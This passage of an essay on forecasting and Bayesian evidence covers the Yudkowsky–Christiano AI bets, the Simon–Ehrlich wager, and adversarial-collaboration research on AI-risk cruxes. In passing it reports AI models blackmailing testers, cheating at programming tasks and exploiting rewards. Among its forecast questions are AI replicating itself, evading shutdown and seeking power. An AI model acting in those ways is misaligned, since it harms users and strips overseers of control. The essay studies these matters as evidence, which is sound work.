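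Yudkowsky keeps his bit despite this argument, because Epoch AI compares the medals with what people knew in June 2025, while the forecasts date from 2021, when AlphaProof did not exist. Most of the evidence arrived before the contest. An observer who saw AI solve four of the six problems in 2024 should have moved towards Yudkowsky's view then, and had less to learn from the medals.

The uneven problems do support Christiano's 2021 complaint that winning gold depends heavily on how hard the year's problems are. For that reason, he also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of the four contests. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for that, so the outcome could not favour either of them. Christiano also said in advance that he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years and still could not solve the hardest problems.

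A larger problem is that the two men mainly disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps, while the forecasts tested how soon it would reach one level. By Epoch AI's account, AI reached gold in fairly small steps, which fits Christiano's view, but it got there sooner than he expected. When the result came in, one reader admitted losing track of which models of the world had led the two men to disagree. For these reasons, 0.19 bits seems a better estimate than the full bit, and even that may be too high.

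### One decade of metal prices

People have drawn much larger conclusions from a single bet. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected population growth to make natural resources scarce and expensive. The economist Julian Simon thought scarcity would be temporary, because high prices lead people to use less, find new supplies and invent substitutes. He challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from autumn 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price rose, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price fell.

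In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. According to Human Progress' *Luck or insight?*, the real price of the basket had fallen by 36%. (The cheque was in 1990 dollars, which were worth much less than the dollars of 1980.)

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reports that most environmental economics textbooks tell the story of the bet, and that some people treat it as proof that resource scarcity is not an important problem. Nearly every obituary of Ehrlich, who died in 2026, discussed the bet (Legal Planet, *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet*, 2026).

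Kiel and colleagues ran the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. The decade the two men chose was among the fifteen worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 would have been his best. Paul Kedrosky's count, in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), also shows how much the result depended on the start date. Simon would have won eight of the ten bets that started in the 1980s, but only four of the ten that started in the 1990s.

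These counts are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they look. The 99 periods overlap, so he can win many bets in a row from one long boom in metal prices, and the data contain only about ten separate decades. In an earlier study of ten separate decades, which Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon won five by large margins.

The winner also depends on how price is measured. In the Human Progress article, Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy divide each price by the hourly pay of manual workers to find how long those workers must work to buy the metals. By this measure, Simon wins 54.2% of the ten-year periods from 1900 to 2019. If they leave out years when the United States was at war, he wins 69.9%. They justify this by citing a clause that would have cancelled the original bet in case of war, but the exclusion also removes many periods that Simon would have lost.

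Over the whole 119 years, the price in working time fell by 87%, as Simon's theory would predict. But much of that fall comes from rising wages. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* adjusts only for inflation and leaves out tungsten. Of the other four metals, copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900, and tin and chromium were more expensive.

Bayes' rule shows why one decade could not be such strong evidence. Suppose Simon had a 70% chance of winning if his theory was true and a 30% chance if Ehrlich's was. His win would provide 1.2 bits of evidence for his theory over Ehrlich's. But Kiel and colleagues list many other things that move metal prices within a decade, including recessions, cartels, speculation and political trouble in mining countries. Simon himself expected temporary price spikes. If those influences bring the probabilities closer together, to 55%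 and 45%, the win provides only 0.29 bits.

Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that prices reflect how scarce one resource is compared with others, so a bet on prices could not show whether resources as a whole were running out.

Refused bets also belong in the record. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, which he declined. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak conclude in *Care to Wager Again?* that the outcome over the first decade favours Ehrlich and Schneider on the measures that can be checked. But some of the questions could hardly have separated the theories. For example, one question listed in Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* was whether the air would contain more carbon dioxide in 2004 than in 1994. Someone who agreed with Simon about human ingenuity could have been as sure as Ehrlich that it would.

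### The destination and the path

Ehrlich didn't accept that he had lost the argument. The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013) quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and, as he passes the tenth floor, says things are going well so far. Although Ehrlich had been wrong about the ten years of the bet, he still claimed to know where the world was heading and expected the metals to become more expensive eventually.

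Someone can reasonably claim to know how something will end without knowing when or by what steps. For example, a person can be almost certain that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, points out that physics made it easier to predict that people would one day send a probe to the Moon than to predict the year, or what rockets would be able to do five years later. He says Yudkowsky's view of AI is similar. Yudkowsky thinks he knows roughly how the development of superhuman AI will end if nobody stops it, but claims no special insight into the headlines of the next few years.

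Yudkowsky gave his own reasons in an online conversation that he published with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies when powerful AI might arrive. He compared the arrival of human-level AI to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. A historian can fit the flight into a long trend in transport, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone at the time could have used such a trend to predict it. Cotra, speaking for Christiano, replied that the first aeroplane flew badly and that aircraft changed how people travelled only after years of investment. Christiano expected AI to follow the same course.

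Yudkowsky expected a sudden end and Christiano a gradual change, but both expected the near future to look fairly ordinary. Until the end begins, both would forecast by extending the same trends. If the two theories give every near-term event the same probability, every likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand settled near-term questions would not favor either theory.

### Does a better theory have to win somewhere?

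Christiano doubted that his forecasts and Yudkowsky's were so similar. He offered to bet on almost any question about AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose, and suggested questions about spending on AI, the source of its profits and how often trends break. He argued that his beliefs about advanced AI came from the same understanding of technology as his beliefs about next year, so if that understanding was better than Yudkowsky's, it should produce better forecasts somewhere. He promised to take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts were about as good as his own on the questions where they disagreed.

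Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's repeated claim that reality surprises people who think as Christiano does. That is a claim about forecasting, and Christiano thought anyone who makes it should be willing to bet on something. If the two of them agreed about all the observable facts and differed only about the end, he would call it a draw, but then Yudkowsky could not claim that experience supported his view.

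Yudkowsky thought Christiano should be the one to make predictions, because Christiano's theory made the narrower claim. Someone who believes progress will stay smooth should be able to list the trends that will hold, while someone who thinks trends sometimes break cannot say which ones. Bensinger says that Yudkowsky repeatedly offered to bet against a large enough set of such predictions.

Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, criticized this as a request for Christiano to take all the risk while Yudkowsky judged him against an unwritten standard. Turner said he gave no credit for hours spent trying to find a bet, because rewarding the appearance of effort encourages people to wear their opponents out. In his view, a theory should limit what its holder expects to see. As a contrast, he described a theory of his own that he once gave up immediately because of a single experimental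 result, until he noticed that he had read the data backwards.

Yudkowsky's difficulty has a partial solution, because someone who can't predict which trends will break can still predict how many. Christiano gave an example in which Yudkowsky assigns each of five surprising events a 20% chance and Christiano assigns each 5%. If none of them happens, the result favors Christiano by a factor of 2.4, or about 1.2 bits. If exactly one happens, it favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.

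Yudkowsky and Christiano did name some signs to watch for. Yudkowsky said the world would look a little more like the one Christiano expected if companies spent over $50 billion on training a single model, and much more like it at $10 trillion. Christiano said he would be surprised by a clever new idea that improved AI more than a fourfold increase in computing power would. But most of the signs had no deadline, and Yudkowsky pointed out that his own could count for Christiano's theory but not against it.

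Yudkowsky had a better argument against giving sceptics too much credit for short-term success. Suppose a sceptic predicts every January that some invention will not arrive within five years, and it arrives after twenty. She will be right about fifteen times and wrong about five, with all the mistakes at the end. Her long run of successes is weak evidence of foresight, because someone who expected the invention in year twenty would have made the same correct predictions. Yudkowsky recalled asking a group of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. AI passed it the year after the two-year period ended.

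Turner is right that someone who declines to forecast should not get credit for having been right, but a penalty is harder to justify. A fair approach is to score her as if she had given the standard forecast at the time, such as the combined forecast on Metaculus. She then ranks below anyone who beats that forecast and above anyone who does worse. Declining to forecast does not change the plausibility of her theory about the distant outcome, which still depends on the arguments for it, and those may be weak.

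### The charge of unfalsifiability

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They claim that training gives an AI strange preferences that its makers did not intend and cannot predict. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that this theory has no testable consequences for existing AI systems. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose work, they say, critics expect to destroy the world. They think a theory of how training works should predict something about the systems that companies are already training, though they don't demand an example of a murderous superintelligence. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

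Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from current systems, including a model that blackmailed people in a test, one that regularly cheated at programming tasks, and a chatbot that praised Hitler. They think one would expect this behaviour if AI has alien drives, and the opposite if making AI nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, so the behaviour fits a theory of human-like drives better.

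Under Bayes' rule, both sides may be right. A likelihood ratio always compares two particular theories, so the same behaviour can favour alien drives over "it is easy to make AI nice" and also favour human-like drives over alien ones.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies train chatbots to appear friendly, and that an AI too weak to win has no reason to attack. Suppose friendly behaviour from today's systems has a probability of 99% if their motives are good and 90% if they are not. Observing it then gives about 0.14 bits of evidence that their motives are good. A million friendly conversations do not give a million times as much, because after the first few thousand, the next one is very likely to be friendly under either theory.

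Because the likelihood ratio provides so little evidence, the disagreement comes down to people's prior odds. Barnett and colleagues compare the AI to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be trying to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that most goals that would make an AI act friendly now would have terrible results once it became powerful. The cookie analogy assumes much of what it is supposed to prove, because people have long experience with coworkers who bring cookies but none with superhuman AI.

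When the Effective Altruism Forum republished the essay by Barnett and colleagues, several readers defended the argument for doom. One said that a logical argument is also a reason to believe something, that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are much more capable, and that when researchers do produce it in the laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another thought the essay should have answered the best version of the argument, which needs only an AI whose goals differ from what people want, even if those goals are not alien.

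A third reader addressed the claim that Yudkowsky deserves credit for foreseeing how today's AI misbehaves. Researchers had seen programs exploit badly chosen rewards before he wrote about the danger. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, so it rode in circles. A forecast that AI would exploit its rewards was correct, but people in the field could have made it from what they already knew, so its success gives no particular support to Yudkowsky's theory.

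Barnett had made a similar complaint before the essay, and one defender of the doom argument replied with an analogy about a dog in a burning house. Someone who says the fire will kill the dog makes many successful predictions against people who expect the fire to go out. But if her opponent expects the fire to grow and the dog to survive anyway, neither can make such predictions against the other until the end. On this account, a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to another theory, and the optimist shares the blame equally.

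A critic replied that some theories are worse than others whatever they are compared with. Unlike "the sky is green", "the sky may or may not be green" cannot turn out false. If the first theory gives green a 99% chance and the second gives it 50%, a green sky favours the first by a factor of 2, and any other colour favours the second by a factor of 50. The cautious theory can still gain and lose support, but it gains little when a bolder rival is right. So the charge of unfalsifiability is no reason to think a theory false, but it is a reason to ask where very high confidence in the theory came from, since that confidence cannot have come from successful predictions.

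### Ends that came and ends that did not

The Moon probe is a good example of a predictable destination. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket that burns hydrogen and oxygen can have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. To reach the 8 kilometres per second needed for a low orbit, ignoring gravity and air resistance, it must start with about six times its final mass. Such a rocket is difficult but possible to build. Nobody could have worked out from the rocket equation that the technology would come through a German wartime missile and a contest between two superpowers, or that a Soviet probe would hit the Moon in 1959.

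The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6°C. Modern estimates are lower, but he was right about the direction and roughly right about the size. But he thought a doubling would take about 3,000 years at the rate people were then burning coal, whereas it may take only two or three centuries from the start of industrialisation.

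Other predicted outcomes looked just as certain but never happened. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain's coal consumption could not keep growing at 3.5% a year, and that the country's prosperity would therefore have to stop growing too. He considered substitutes for coal but dismissed them. Coal output did peak, in 1913, but Britain became several times richer using oil, gas and other sources of energy. Ehrlich's book predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a small fraction of that number, partly because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice.

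All four cases were chosen in hindsight, so they can't show how often such claims come true. They do suggest that the predictions differed in how well their assumptions had been tested. Tsiolkovsky and Arrhenius relied on physics that other people had tested in the laboratory, on questions unrelated to the Moon or the future climate. Their theories had already succeeded on those questions, as Christiano would require, though not by predicting the next few years of rocketry or coal burning. Jevons and Ehrlich had sound arithmetic about growth and limits, but their conclusions also depended on people failing to adapt, an assumption neither man had tested.

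A claim about where things will end up is also easier to assess if it comes with a rate. If a theory implies that some disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of thirty years without one is 21%. Thirty such years are therefore about 2.2 bits of evidence against the theory, compared with a theory on which the disaster never happens. At 0.5% a year, they are only 0.2 bits. If someone predicts only that the disaster will happen eventually, no number of years without it can count against the prediction.

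Yudkowsky's claim depends on how capable AI becomes, so the years before anyone builds a superhuman system provide little evidence about it. But he also argues that training does not produce the goals its designers intend, and researchers can study that in much weaker systems. Barnett and colleagues think the results so far count against him, because successive versions of GPT have become much better at following instructions. His defenders answer that a system can learn to follow instructions without acquiring the goals behind them.

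## Near-term questions chosen to bear on a distant one

Yudkowsky's critics and defenders disagree about what to conclude from today's AI systems, and both interpret the results after seeing them. Forecasting researchers have tried asking people in advance which near-term events would change their minds about a distant question, and by how much. A question is called a crux if people can settle it fairly soon and its answer would change someone's credence about the distant question.

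### Four probabilities

Suppose the distant event, U, is an AI catastrophe by 2100. The near-term event, C, is that independent testers find an AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown by the end of 2030. To test whether C is a crux for someone, a researcher asks her how likely she thinks U is, how likely she thinks C is, and how likely U would be with C and without it. Her four answers must satisfy the law of total probability:

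P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose a worried person puts U at 20% and C at 40%, and would raise her estimate of U to 26% if C happened. To be consistent, she must lower it to 16% if C does not happen, because 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16% = 20%. If she says her estimate would stay at 20% without C, her answers contradict each other, and the researcher can ask her which one she wants to change.

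A sceptic might put U at 0.12% and C at 5%, and say that C would raise her estimate of U to 1%. If C does not happen, her estimate must fall to about 0.07%. The law also limits how much alarming news she can expect. She could not give C a 20% chance and still say it would raise her estimate to 1%, because her current estimate of U would then have to be at least 0.2%.

### Value of information

A question is of little use to someone if no answer would change her mind, or if only one answer would and she is almost sure that she will get the other. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) combines these two considerations in a measure called value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to one question to change her credence about another.

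They measure a change of credence with a formula known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

If a person's credence is p, D(p ‖ q) is how much better a log score she expects from stating p than from stating q. The value of information is the average of this gain over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

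value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C) ‖ P(U))

She would learn the most from an infallible oracle who told her whether U will happen. That answer would be worth

maximum = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U)

Dividing the first figure by the second gives the question's share of the maximum. With base-2 logarithms, C is worth 0.0106 bits to the worried person, out of a maximum of 0.72, so its share is 1.5%. C is worth only 0.0010 bits to the sceptic, but her maximum is 0.0134, so its share is 7.8%. She has little left to learn because she is already almost certain about U, but she would learn a larger share of it from C than the worried person would.

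These figures describe only what a person expects to learn. Someone with poor judgement may give a high value to a question that has no bearing on U, or zero value to a question that matters a great deal.

### Would the answer bring two people closer?

The worried person and the sceptic might both learn from C and still end up further apart.

| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
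|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| If C happens | 26% | 1% | 25.0 | 26 |
| If C does not happen | 16% | 0.07% | 15.9 | 217 |

If C happens, the gap between the two estimates widens in percentage points, but the ratio of the worried person's estimate to the sceptic's falls from 167 to 26. If C does not happen, the gap narrows and the ratio grows. A government weighing expected deaths against the cost of a precaution would care mostly about the gap. But the ratio better reflects how far the sceptic has moved, since her estimate would rise more than eightfold if C happened.

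The two people would also expect different gaps. The worried person, who gives C a 40% chance, expects an average gap of 19.6 points, hardly less than today's. The sceptic, who gives C only 5%, expects 16.4. Someone whose probabilities are consistent cannot expect her own estimate to rise or fall on average, so each of them expects any average change to be in the other's estimate.

McCaslin and colleagues' measure for pairs of people, value of discrimination, needs a rule for each of these choices. It takes the disagreement between estimates a and b to be D(a ‖ b) + D(b ‖ a), which reflects both the gap and the ratio. For the probability of C, it uses a compromise, w, obtained from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The odds here are 2:3 and 1:19, so w is about 16%. Then

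value of discrimination = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if C + (1 − w) × disagreement if not C]

The disagreement in the example is 1.53 bits now and would be about 1.28 bits after either answer. The value of discrimination is therefore 0.25 bits, or 17% of the original disagreement. The two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer if this value is positive, and more if it is negative.

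### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues applied these measures to real disagreements. Their experiment ran in April and May 2023 and produced the estimates of 25% and 0.1% that Karger described in his interview. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds.

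The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Many were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the size of the gap is not evidence of how far experts in general disagree.

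The distant question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

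The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected.

A survey at the end counts against misunderstanding as an explanation for the persistent gap, because each group's summary of the other's best arguments mostly matched what the other group had written. But one reader of a summary post by the Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, which was that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

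### What the participants said would change their minds

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that took people about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour. For every question, they asked for P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), and calculated P(U | not C) from the law of total probability. This saved time but meant they could no longer do most of the consistency checking. They could still catch forecasts that no value of P(U | not C) would make consistent, and they discarded 13, about 2% of the total, as incoherent.

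The table gives median answers to some of the questions, all with deadlines around 2030. Each median may come from a different person, so the rows need not satisfy the law of total probability.

| Event | Chance of event, concerned | Chance of event, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
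| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction through AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% |
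| The American economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

Economic growth of 4% had no value of information for the median member of either group, although people often discuss growth as a sign that dangerous AI is near. Many participants did not see it as relevant to the risk, or thought 4% too ordinary to be a signal. A law requiring tests before companies release AI systems also had no value of information for the median member of either group, nor did AI writing academic articles and popular apps.

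The value of a question also depends on how likely people think a surprising answer is. The sceptics would raise their estimate to 1.3% if AI killed large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. But they gave this only about a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030, so they did not expect to learn much from the question.

For each group, the most valuable question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would pay most attention to superforecasters, and the concerned group to alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend. If alignment researchers changed their minds, the median sceptic's view would stay the same. One sceptic said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they could not convince him now, he was not sure he should follow them when they changed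 their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly assumed that if people they trust changed their minds, strong new evidence must have turned up. If so, forecasters answering these questions are predicting whether someone will find convincing evidence, without having to identify that evidence.

Even the question with the highest median value in each group was worth only about 1% or 2% of an oracle's answer. If we pick the best question for each person separately, the medians rise to 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. These medians are probably too high, because anyone who makes more than thirty rough forecasts will make some mistakes, and choosing each person's highest value favours questions where mistakes happened to raise it.

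### One point out of twenty-three

The question about replication and evading deactivation was expected to do the most to reduce disagreement between the groups. A conclusion from ARC Evals (now METR), an organisation that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities, or from a similar project would count. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. In 49 of the 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other question.

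They illustrate its effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, who were the median pair by value of discrimination.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

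The compromise probability for the pair is 22%, and the value of discrimination is 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a fall of 1.2 points in the pair's 22.7-point gap. But the 5.35% is a fall in the logarithmic measure, and weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives a fall of about 1.0 point. By either figure, more than 90% of the disagreement would remain.

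Blake would hardly change his view whatever the answer. A positive answer would move Yael further from him, while a negative one would make Yael less worried. They expect to agree more only because they both think a negative answer is more likely. Other participants would react differently. Some concerned people said a positive answer would reassure them, because it would show that testers were good enough to catch dangerous abilities in time.

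A much better crux is possible in theory. In an example by Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused an economic boom by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. Because they agree about what the boom would mean for the risk, learning whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement. The real participants disagreed about what events would mean for the risk. After the same alarming test result, the median concerned participant would say 25% and the median sceptic 1%.

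Such disagreements can also mean that the answer to a question widens the gap between people's forecasts. The question about alignment researchers had the strongest effect of this kind. In the median pair, one participant, Riley, put the probability of catastrophe at 30% and would lower it to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, but raise it to about 34% if they did not. The other, Claire, put it at 0.0000001% and would not change it either way. Since both thought the researchers would probably not halve their estimates, they could expect their disagreement to grow by about 10% on the logarithmic measure.

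### Arguments with many steps

Participants also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments. If, by 2030, there were a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had studied it carefully thought should work, most members of the concerned group would have lowered their estimates sharply, and the group's median would have fallen to 2%. The sceptics were just as likely to expect such a solution, but they wanted to see what happened in the real world, and their median would not have changed.

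The sceptics thought that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail at some step. Many said that extinction would require a series of things to go wrong. Some concerned participants made the reverse argument, that survival would require a series of things to go right. If extinction needs five independent failures with a 30% chance each, its probability is 0.2%. If survival needs five independent successes with an 80% chance each, the probability of extinction is 67%. Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is about which list of steps describes the world and whether the steps are independent.

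Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Readers of the institute's summary post were not convinced that the experiment showed this. One said that the concerned group might trust long arguments only about AI, which could be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves. A sceptic can point out that AI has never wiped anyone out, while someone who expects a break with the past needs several steps to explain why it will happen.

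A third reader accepted this explanation but thought it did not help the concerned group, because complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. In his view, if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence that it is not good enough. He would have seen the experiment differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1% or 2%. His conclusion assumes that their records are a guide to this question too, although most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical forecasts over two years or less.

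### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The disasters were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave a 30% chance.

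| When at least one of these disasters happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians for separate questions, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%.)

The concerned group thought the danger would mostly come this century, while the sceptics thought it was spread over the whole period. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable thinking before 2100, but the sceptics expected a long delay after that before AI took control. They thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would develop more slowly than software, and societies might decide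 against using the most powerful systems.

Part of the agreement arises because the organisers asked about a much wider range of disasters than the existential catastrophe in their main question. For that narrower event, the estimates remained more than a hundredfold apart. Nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead. The answers do correct the common belief that the sceptics think AI is harmless. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." They mainly think there will be more time to deal with the risk, which affects how urgently a government should act.

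### Looking for better questions

Perhaps the participants had not found the best questions. McCaslin and colleagues searched more systematically between May 2022 and October 2023, interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer asked each person to estimate the probability of extinction through AI by 2100, and then to name events by a nearer date, such as 2030, that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Repeating this for two later dates produced a simple tree of warning signs leading towards extinction. Anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

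The interviewers and five colleagues turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise terms. One was whether AI systems would take over enough government functions by 2030 to do serious harm. Serious harm would include freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how each would change their view of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to compare how informative 13 of the new questions were with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions with deadlines in 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two sets were equally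 good. For later deadlines, the new questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The new questions were worth nine times as much as the popular ones, but the popular ones were worth very little. The best of them was worth 0.28% of an oracle's answer. Users of forecasting websites pick questions that interest them, and nobody had chosen these for what they would reveal about extinction. The best new question, about large numbers of deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, was worth 6.3%, and its deadline appears to be 2050. The best one for 2030 was the question about government functions, at 3.6%. These are averages over eight people, so one or two raters who would change their minds a lot could account for much of the result.

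The raters also had to judge small probabilities over many decades, and they made some of the forecasts in a minute or less. All eight were fairly sceptical about AI risk, so their scores are weak evidence of which questions would be informative to someone who puts the probability of extinction at 20%. The experts' own answers suggest they would value different questions. They were more interested in whether researchers had managed to align AI, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, much as in the adversarial collaboration.

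The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic but improbable events, which have little value of information. Several weaker signs together might be more useful, but their values cannot be added up, because the events may be related. An AI that seeks power is more likely in a world where AI can also write and release better AI, so people who already know about the first learn less from the second. Ten cruxes that each remove 5% of a disagreement might therefore together remove far less than half of it. Nobody in the adversarial collaboration forecast how they would react to several events at once.

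### When the answers arrive

Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration have deadlines around the end of 2030. People may disagree about whether an event meets a question's terms. The question about replication, for example, requires testers to conclude that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation when operating outside the laboratory.

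The question about disabling an AI covers systems that cost at least $10 million to develop. It lists several kinds of power-seeking, including hacking, taking control of a bank account, and resisting the developer's attempts to limit the AI's activities. If an AI broke into another company's computers, and its developer stopped that copy but kept using the model, people could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had tried to "disable" the system.

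Even if everyone agrees on the answer, participants may not change their minds as they said they would. When a sceptic forecasts her reaction to an AI that resists shutdown, she may imagine a harmless technicality, while a concerned person imagines an AI defying a government. Each person's estimate is an average over the versions of the event they consider likely. If the real event is much milder or much worse than the sceptic imagined, she can reasonably depart from her forecast, but she could also give that reason to avoid changing her mind at all.

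The experiment also gives some evidence that people predict their own reactions badly. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them during the eight weeks because governments were paying more attention. On the question about two deadly AI events, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe if both happened was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long version, so the events went from raising the group's estimate to lowering it. With 11 people in each group, a few unusual answers can also move a median a long way, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that chance could explain the ranking of many of the questions.

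Results counted before the deadline are likely to be a biased sample. A question about whether something will happen by the end of 2030 can be answered yes as soon as it happens, but it cannot be answered no until 2031. The concerned group gave higher probabilities to most of the events, so an early count will tend to make its forecasts look better than they are. For people like Blake and Yael, an early yes on replication would also widen the gap between them from 22.7 points to 30.3. A no would narrow the gap, but it cannot come until the deadline has passed.

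## Measuring a forecaster's skill

After 2030, researchers will be able to score everyone who forecast those questions. An average Brier score alone won't show who is skilled, because it also depends on luck and on how hard the questions were. If ten out of a hundred events happen, a person who gave each of the hundred a 10% chance will average 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular event. Someone else may average 0.09 on much harder questions.

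### Three parts of a Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated skill from difficulty in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). If we group together the forecasts that state the same probability, then

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on five days and a 10% chance on five others. It rains on four of the first five days and on none of the other five.

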